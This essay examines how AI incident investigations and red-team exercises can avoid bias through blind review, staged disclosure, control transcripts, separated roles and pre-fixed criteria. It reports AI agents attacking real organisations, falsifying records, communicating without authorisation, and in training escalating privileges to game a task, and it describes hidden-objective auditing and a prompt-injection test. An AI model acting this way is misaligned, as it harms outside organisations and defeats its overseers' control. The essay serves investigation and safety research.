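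The results came from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors used the odds ratio, which here is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. A value below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the odds ratio from assessors who knew the treatment was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51 (0.80 × 0.64), so a treatment that cut the odds of failure by a fifth would seem to cut them nearly in half.

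The unblinded assessors were lenient with both groups, but especially with patients who had received the new treatment, which they had reason to hope would work. They recorded 421 failures instead of 649 in that group, and 563 instead of 686 in the other.

The two sets of assessors still agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials that had the data. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Most disagreements cancelled out, but a small surplus in one direction was enough to distort the result. A red team that checks its judges by measuring how often they agree could easily miss such a bias.

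The ratio varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors did not produce a more optimistic estimate. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expected the bias to be worse for more subjective outcomes. The ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, which fits that expectation, but chance could explain the difference.

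Later reviews give some support to the idea that blinding matters more when outcomes are subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no effect of blinding in studies that pooled objective and subjective outcomes (a ratio of 1.01), but found exaggerated benefits when unblinded assessors judged subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from comparisons within the same trial as moderate certainty and from comparisons between trials as low certainty.

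By analogy, blinding should help little with counting the messages an agent sent and much more with judging whether a message was deceptive. The analogy is reasonable, but the 36% exaggeration may not apply to AI, because a surgeon assessing a new operation and an engineer reading transcripts may differ in how much they hope for a particular result.

### Knowing how badly it ended

Most incident investigators learn the outcome first, because it is the reason for the investigation. *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (Lea, 2025) describes an experiment on how knowing the outcome affects judgement.

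The 212 participants were members of the public, healthcare staff and experts in patient safety. Each read about three fictional hospital incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, together with the findings of an investigation. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death. The outcome of each incident varied between participants, but the events leading up to it stayed the same.

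On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The staff had done exactly the same things. Participants also chose from a list of recommendations, two of which were punitive. The table gives the share of each group that chose a punitive one:

| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
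|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Safety experts (41) | 15% | 12% | 24% |

The proportion doubled among staff when the patient died, as Lea writes. Lea says it also doubled among experts, but the number there rose from six people to ten, which is a weak basis for any conclusion about experts.

The choice of judge also affected ratings more than the outcome did. Clinical safety experts rated responsibility 0.85 points lower than the public did, about three times the difference between ratings for a death and ratings for little or no harm. An organisation that hid the outcome but gave the review to untrained people might therefore get harsher verdicts than one that used experts and told them the outcome.

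The participants came from Twitter/X, worked alone, and saw all three outcomes, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about. In the published version, *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) accept that some of the effects appear small, but argue that they could add up when many people make many decisions in one investigation. They may be right, but the experiment covered one person's decisions at a time, so it couldn't show whether the effects accumulate or cancel out.

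This is outcome bias, which can turn into confirmation bias if an investigator decides that someone must have been reckless and then searches for proof. The experiment didn't test blinding, since everyone learned the outcome. Lea says researchers should test blinding investigators to patient outcomes.

Knowing whether an attack worked could easily bias a reviewer's judgment of an AI agent's conduct. Suppose two agents try the same attack on two servers, and it fails on one only because an engineer had updated the software the night before. A reviewer should judge both agents equally reckless, and that is easier without knowing which attack worked. People deciding whom to warn and how quickly do need to know.

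### Evidence first, then context

A blinded reviewer may need some of the hidden facts. Forensic scientists have a method for revealing them one at a time, called linear sequential unmasking.

The method addresses a fault in the FBI's work on the Madrid print. *Biased and Biasing* describes how examiners can reason backwards, letting a suspect's print guide what they see in the print from the crime scene. An official review found that circular reasoning contributed to the mistake. Partly because of this finding, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the crime-scene print to the suspect's.

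Examiners who use the method study the evidence and write down what they observe before they see the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, they may then make only limited changes to that first analysis and must document any change. An expanded version applies the same idea to other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it orders the remaining information by how likely it is to bias the expert, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the task. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet for using this version in laboratory casework.

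An AI incident team could adapt it by revealing information in this order:

1. The transcript, including the agent's instructions, with names and the outcome removed.
2. Technical facts, such as the agent's permissions and whether its task was possible.
3. What happened as a result of the agent's actions.
4. The model and its developer.
5. Other reviewers' verdicts and the explanation the company favours.

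At the first step, the reviewer records a verdict and a confidence level. At each later step, the reviewer either keeps them or changes them and writes down why.

In a hypothetical case, an agent logs in to a server outside its test network. After reading the transcript, a reviewer is 80% confident that the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions. The reviewer then learns from the technical facts that the organisers had mistakenly listed the server as a permitted target, and with good reason lowers that confidence to 20%. If the reviewer had instead lowered it at the fourth step, after learning that a respected company had built the model, anyone reading the log could see that no new information about the agent's behaviour had prompted the change.

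The main objection is that context is often part of the evidence. Without it, a reviewer of the Hugging Face transcripts might think "the board" means a company's directors. Defenders of the method can reply that reviewers still get the context eventually. The organisers could supply a glossary of the agents' terms at the first step, since it is relevant and reveals little about the answer, and hold back the company's theory until the last step.

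This reply is convincing as long as somebody chooses the order sensibly. But assessors can still end up defending their first verdict. Someone who has written "deliberate deception, 90%" may read the technical facts as support for it. The limits on later changes could make this worse by making a poor first verdict harder to revise. Giving the complete file to a second person who hasn't seen the first verdict would help detect this.

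Recording a judgement first also doesn't prevent later influence. Recchia's freelancers gave their own probabilities before they saw GPT-4's answers, but still grew more confident in the wrong ones. But because the freelancers recorded their probabilities at each stage, the researchers could see when their confidence changed. A log would let an incident team see when its own judgements changed. The evidence for the method comes mostly from experiments in which context swayed experts, and these don't show how much more accurate experts become when they follow it.

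### A blind test on AI models

The closest example in AI is an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend) and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the hidden objective was. Three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

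This is encouraging, because the teams couldn't succeed just by confirming a theory they had been given. But every team was blind, so the game couldn't show how much blinding reduced bias. Measuring that would have required other teams that started with a theory, preferably a wrong one, and a comparison of how often each kind found the true objective. The game tested whether people can detect a hidden flaw, and four teams are too few even to estimate a success rate precisely.

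Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator because people can't replay the same game once they know the answer. The AI investigator starts each run with no memory of the last. Their benchmark has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

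The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the guesses correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. These rates are generous, since few people would be satisfied with an incident report that offered ten explanations and got one right.

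One comparison in the benchmark comes close to testing the effect of hiding earlier findings. In some runs, investigators could read summaries of conversations that an automated auditing program called Petri had already held with the model. Their overall success rate was slightly lower in these runs, at 30.9%. Investigators that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those without them. Half of those that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised.

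The effect of the summaries depended on whether they pointed toward the right answer. With them, the investigator correctly identified models that defer to users, even when the users are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But for models with a strong concern for animal welfare, its correct identifications fell from 60 to 37 of 64 runs. Someone else's findings can save an investigator a lot of work, but misleading ones can use up the time it needed to find the answer.

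It isn't a clean test of blinding, because the summaries contained real evidence as well as suggestions, and people may use such material better than a small AI model does. A cleaner test would give some investigators a short false theory and no evidence.

*AuditBench* also can't show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in it has one. An investigator who always expects to find something wrong will do well on such a test.

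### Ordinary transcripts as controls

Investigators can test for false accusations by mixing the incident transcripts with ordinary ones and not telling reviewers which are which. Forensic scientists have a similar method, the evidence line-up, in which an examiner has to pick out the right match among several wrong ones.

In an invented example, a team suspects that the agents in an incident hid their actions from people. The team mixes 40 transcripts from the incident with 40 from ordinary runs of the same model on similar tasks. The reviewers flag concealment in 30 of the incident transcripts and 12 of the ordinary ones.

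The reviewers saw concealment in 75% of the incident transcripts and in 30% of the control transcripts, which came from runs unrelated to the incident. The difference is 45 percentage points, but the samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 25 to 65. Without the controls, the team would report that 75% of the agents in its sample hid their actions.

The interpretation of the 75% depends on whether the 12 flagged controls are false alarms. If all 12 are, the reviewers wrongly flag about 30% of harmless transcripts, and some of their 30 incident flags are probably wrong too. If they also never miss a real case, the earlier correction for a judge's errors gives a true rate of (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) / (1 + 0.70 − 1), or 64%, which is about 26 of the 40.

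Alternatively, the 12 may be real cases of concealment. The 75% could then be correct, but concealment would also be common when nothing has gone wrong, which would make it less distinctive of the incident. The team has to reread the 12 to find out, and it may learn more from them than from the 30.

The same 80 transcripts could also be used to measure how knowing which ones came from the incident affects reviewers' judgments. The team would randomly assign reviewers to read the transcripts either blind or with the incident transcripts labeled. Suppose the informed reviewers flag 34 incident transcripts and 8 ordinary ones, a gap of 26, compared with 18 for the blind reviewers. With enough reviewers to rule out chance, the team could attribute the extra eight to the labels, because everything else was the same.

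Good controls are hard to choose. If the ordinary transcripts are all short and dull, reviewers will soon notice and identify them by length. In a blind review of the Hugging Face attack, ExploitGym agents that never found the message board would have been easy to recognise because they had no messages from other agents. The roughly 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack would have been harder to distinguish from the attackers. They would be good controls for studying why agents attacked, but not for studying how the board affected agents in general.

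The organisers should also keep the proportion of controls secret. A reviewer who knows that half the transcripts are ordinary may try to flag the other half.

### Where blinding breaks down

Removing a model's name doesn't always hide which model it is. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight AI models answer 620 medical questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places.

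For 200 of the questions, they repeated the ranking with the names visible. The preference was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without them, so hiding the names did not reduce it. They think the judges respond to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning. A model's idea of a good answer probably affects both what it writes and what it rewards, so it could prefer its own work without recognising it.

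GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference of any judge, at 2.94 places. This makes the Hugging Face investigators' reliance on Sol to read the transcripts more concerning. Ranking medical answers is very different from judging whether an agent behaved deceptively, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions. But the result suggests that removing the model's name from those transcripts would not have been enough. Having a model from another developer read some of them would have been a better precaution.

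A model's choices, as well as its prose, can reveal which model it is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a simple classifier given only the items a model had selected in a task identified the right one of ten models 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. People may be worse at this, but engineers who work with a model every day often recognise its habits. Blinding can also fail in medical trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which it had clearly failed, for example because ceramic material on an X-ray revealed which treatment the patient had received.

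After reviewers have given their verdicts, a team can check whether its blinding worked by asking them to guess which model produced each transcript and whether it came from the incident. If they guess much better than chance, the team should report the review as only partly blind.

Famous incidents are even harder to disguise. By September 2026, almost anyone qualified to review the Hugging Face transcripts would have read that 700 agents had attacked the company. Dror and colleagues could choose experts who had never seen Mayfield's fingerprint, but that is harder in a field with only a few small groups of qualified reviewers. In the first days, before the story is public, a company could collect blind verdicts from employees who took no part in the response. Later reviewers will know about the incident, but they can still work without knowing which transcripts are controls or what their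 colleagues concluded.

Redaction can also remove the fact that decides the case. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Someone hiding the victim's identity might delete the passage in which the model worked this out, and a blind reviewer would then see an agent attacking what it seemed to think was a practice target. Replacing the victim's name with "a real company" would keep the important fact. The redactor has to know what the case is about to make that choice, so they can't also be a blind reviewer.

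## Separated roles and criteria fixed in advance

Blind assessment already gives the redactor and the reviewer separate jobs. Separating roles extends this division to the rest of the work, so that different people set the questions, gather the evidence, judge it and decide what to do next. This is meant to keep an expectation someone forms during one task from influencing the next unnoticed.

Separating roles is different from making an inquiry independent. A company can divide the tasks among its own employees, and an outside reviewer can do all of them alone.

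### Where one job meets the next

An investigation or red-team exercise involves roughly seven jobs: setting the questions, writing the instructions, testing the system or collecting records, judging the results, explaining them, editing the report, and deciding whether to release the report or, after a red-team exercise, the model. Feffer and colleagues found that some red-team exercises give people only the job of writing attacks, while others have separate roles for attacking, judging and reporting.

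In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each investigated an incident in its own tests. All three therefore had a conflict of roles, but this doesn't prove that any of them distorted its findings.

People who write instructions for a question they set themselves can easily leave something out because they already know what they meant. In late July, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what the models can do, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to an AISI post quoted by Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions, none successful as far as it knew. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI named five factors that may have contributed,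 and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

Leaving the limits out of the instructions makes some sense when testing how much an agent can do, since any limit might lower its score. A colleague whose only job was to write the instructions would have been more likely to ask which targets were off limits, though AISI may have had such a colleague who also didn't ask.

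If the same person writes the instructions and carries out the test, nobody finds out whether the instructions are clear. In Anthropic's tests, though, dividing these jobs between two companies helped cause the failure. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but the environment its partner Irregular supplied was connected. Anthropic writes that neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

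A tester who also judges the results has a reason to count borderline attacks as successes. Automated attacks can have a similar problem. In some methods, a judge scores each attempt and the attacker uses the score to improve the next one. If the same judge also produces the published success rate, the attacker has had many chances to find harmless outputs that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Using a second judge, which takes no part in the attack, to measure the success rate avoids this.

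Anthropic and Irregular reviewed the transcripts together, although both had contributed to the fault. Their interests partly conflict, because Anthropic's models look better if the environment is blamed and Irregular looks better if the models are. Both companies could accept a misunderstanding between them as the explanation, and it may also be true. Irregular is also conducting its own investigation, which will be a better check if it starts from the transcripts rather than from Anthropic's conclusions.

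When the same people judge the records and explain them, they can fill gaps in the evidence with their explanation. Anthropic's post contains a possible example. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. Anthropic says the model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and in two of them reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later says the model kept going in such runs because it assumed that this was part of the challenge. The earlier passage supports that explanation for only two of the four runs. The transcripts may support it for the other two, but someone writing the explanation from the judges' findings alone would have had to ask whether they did.

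The difference matters because Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, while conceding that the line between the two isn't sharp. Two runs in which the model knew the target was real and attacked it without any such excuse would count against that conclusion.

An editor who didn't write the explanation is more likely to notice when two statements don't match. AISI's post describes one challenge run 122 times, but its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes 122 attempts on two challenges. The post may be a simplification. But 10 runs in 122 is 8%, and if all ten came from one challenge with half the attempts, the rate for that challenge would be 16%.

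OpenAI's report could also have benefited from such an editor. OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The same report describes agents improvising message boards and breaking into OpenAI's systems in the two months before the attack. The combination may have been rare, but readers also need to know that the individual factors were common.

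If the people who decide on publication also edit the report, they can soften it until they are comfortable releasing it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the planned fixes. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings, but OpenAI lists the company among the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. A lawyer's job is to protect the client, which can be a reason to leave things out, though nothing in the report shows that this happened. METR and Redwood might have provided another check, but OpenAI drew on their work without showing them its report before publication.

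### What organisations report against themselves

The three organisations did publish findings that embarrassed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from OpenAI's report. AISI listed its own design choices among the possible causes, and Anthropic accepted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Readers can give these admissions more weight than favourable findings, because an organisation that slanted its report would be less likely to include such admissions.

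OpenAI's report also covers how the behaviour arose in training, which the outside investigators had agreed to leave out. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training process rewarded this. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run.

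These findings are important evidence about the cause, and outsiders probably couldn't have produced them without OpenAI's training records. They also make OpenAI look worse, because they suggest that its own training encouraged the behaviour. An inquiry that excluded the company for the sake of separation would have missed them.

OpenAI's more favourable claims need an outside check. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, when staff already knew what it had to catch. A fairer test would use incidents the system's designers had not seen, and ordinary runs to count false alarms.

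### How fixed criteria help

Separating roles stops one person from carrying an expectation through the whole inquiry, but the team can still change its definition of success once the results arrive. To prevent this, it can write down in advance what it will measure, how it will judge each case and what result would count against its expectation.

Choosing a measure after seeing the results can produce a false finding. Suppose a company has ten ways of measuring whether new training made a model safer, and the training had no effect. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A team that expects an improvement may sincerely come to believe that whichever measure showed one was the best all along.

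AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions depends on a definition of "unsanctioned". Nobody had explicitly told the agents what was forbidden, so AISI presumably had to decide at least part of that definition afterwards. Cybersecurity teams usually avoid this problem by agreeing rules of engagement with a system's owner before an exercise. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red teams to do the same. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a planning stage before the exercise. Some of those teams may have planned carefully without reporting it.

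Criteria can also govern decisions during an incident. Since the attack, OpenAI has expected staff who are called about a monitoring alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the harmless explanation. The June 27 alert was genuine, but OpenAI's staff let the test continue. A rule like this would probably have paused it.

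### Trials before and after registration

Some of the most striking evidence for fixing criteria in advance comes from medicine. Since 2000, researchers have been able to register a clinical trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and state its primary outcome before they have results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

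Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. The later trials had registered their primary outcomes in advance and the earlier ones had not.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers could have presented that as the main result, about half of the trials would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. This fits the idea that researchers in the earlier trials chose their outcomes after seeing the data.

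However, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, since the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results. The drop is so large that registration probably explains some of it, but these data can't show how much.

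### When the plan contains the mistake

A plan fixed in advance can lock in the assumption that most needs testing. If investigators believe that agents deceive people only by lying in messages, they will define deception as lying in messages, apply that definition consistently, and miss every other kind of deception.

In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt developed eight of their twelve searches of the transcripts during their second visit and the other four during their third. They added one of those four, the search for falsified records, only after following up on an earlier search for deception. If they had fixed their list after the second visit, they would probably have missed most of the falsified transcripts.

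AISI also hadn't anticipated how severe its agents' behaviour would be, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A list of harmful actions written before the test might well have left out the worst ones. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge a related objection to their own proposal, that borrowing rules from cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

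The usual remedy is to divide the work into a fixed part, where the team tests its main claim exactly as planned, and an open part, where people can look for anything but the report labels what they find as exploratory. If the team has to change the plan, it keeps the original result in the report and adds a dated amendment that states the change, the reason and which results it had already seen.

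In a hypothetical red-team exercise, a company tests whether it has successfully trained an office assistant to ignore malicious instructions hidden in emails. One employee writes the attack instructions, two others carry out the attacks, and two more judge the runs without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. The manager who will decide on release can read the log but can't edit it.

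| Date | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| March 2 | Plan: 200 attempts on the old version and 200 on the new one, using the same attacks. An attempt succeeds if the assistant sends a confidential test file to an outside address. We will claim an improvement only if the success rate falls by at least half. |
| March 9 | Fixed part: 40 successes against the old version (20%) and 16 against the new one (8%). |
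| March 11 | Open part: testers tried whatever they liked on the new version. In 12 of 50 runs, it copied confidential text into a calendar invitation that outsiders could read. |
| March 12 | Amendment: leaks through calendar invitations now count as successes. The original definition assumed that a leak meant sending a file. We had seen all the results above. |
| March 16 | New fixed part, with fresh attacks: 45 successes in 200 against the old version (22.5%) and 37 in 200 against the new one (18.5%). |

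The first result is correct, since the training made the assistant much less likely to send files. But under the wider definition, the new version still leaks nearly as often as the old one. The last comparison shows a fall of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 4 to a fall of about 12, so the company can't claim an improvement under that definition.

The open part stopped the company from announcing that it had cut leaks by more than half, and because of the fixed part it could not choose whichever definition gave the better result. The team could have applied the new definition to the original 400 runs, but fresh attacks give a fairer test because the team had already seen the original results when it wrote the definition.

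A log also helps when investigators forget what they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt write that they no longer recall some of the searches they ran on their first visit, and that they lost track of which agent had produced one passage of reasoning. Readers who don't know how many searches found nothing can't judge how surprising the successful ones were.

Dated corrections serve the same purpose after publication. On August 3, Anthropic added a note that it had corrected the name of the test involved in OpenAI's incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes more substantial changes to the public accounts of the Hugging Face attack, including an edit that replaced a strong statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. He argues that such changes are a sign of failure only if organisations make them silently. He is right, because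 a visible correction lets readers see which explanation came first and what evidence changed it.

A team that keeps an amendment log can still be biased. It might amend its plan only when a result disappoints it, though a reader can at least notice that pattern in the log.

### Appointing someone to disagree

Logs and fixed plans don't help if nobody thinks of a rival explanation. Some organisations therefore appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured one.

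*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared how well sincere disagreement and a devil's advocate reduce a group's tendency to seek information that supports its favoured option. The participants were 201 employees and managers from various organisations, working in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Sincere disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did.

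In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an appointed one. The sincere dissenter was better than all three at stimulating the group's thinking about solutions. One plausible reason is that people easily dismiss an argument when they know the speaker is only playing a part.

Neither experiment involved incident investigators, and a laboratory group discussion is much shorter than an investigation. Still, the results suggest looking for real disagreement first. Team members could each write down their preferred explanation before discussing the case, and the leader could then ask someone who disagrees with the majority to develop the alternative.

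An appointed dissenter is probably worth having even when everyone agrees, provided the job is to propose a check and not just to argue. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that all its evidence pointed to agents looking for test solutions. A dissenter could have asked whether the agents already had the flags they needed. Someone could have answered that from the records, and the answer would have cast doubt on OpenAI's explanation regardless of what the dissenter believed.

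### What separation costs

Each handover between people can lose information. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt added an anecdote to their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, about an agent that seemed to have agreed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment. Without the transcript, they couldn't confirm whether the agent had done so. An editor who has never seen the records has this problem with every sentence. The organisers can reduce it by letting editors question the people who judged the evidence and by recording the answers.

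Separating these roles also takes time. Anthropic started its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It began notifying the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had first recruited separate teams to collect, judge and explain the transcripts, the warnings would have come later. An organisation can avoid this delay by deciding separately whether to send a warning. It can do so once it has good reason to think that someone's systems are at risk, and leave the explanation of the model's behaviour to a slower process.

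Small teams can't fill seven roles. The Hugging Face inquiry had only three outside investigators. OpenAI selected the records and AI agents did most of the analysis, but the three investigators still directed that analysis, drew the conclusions and wrote the report. In a team that size, it is probably most useful to have different people gather a set of records and judge it, because a judge who searched for the evidence already knows what it is supposed to show. Two people can each judge the records that the other collected. Someone working alone can still write and date the criteria before opening the first transcript.
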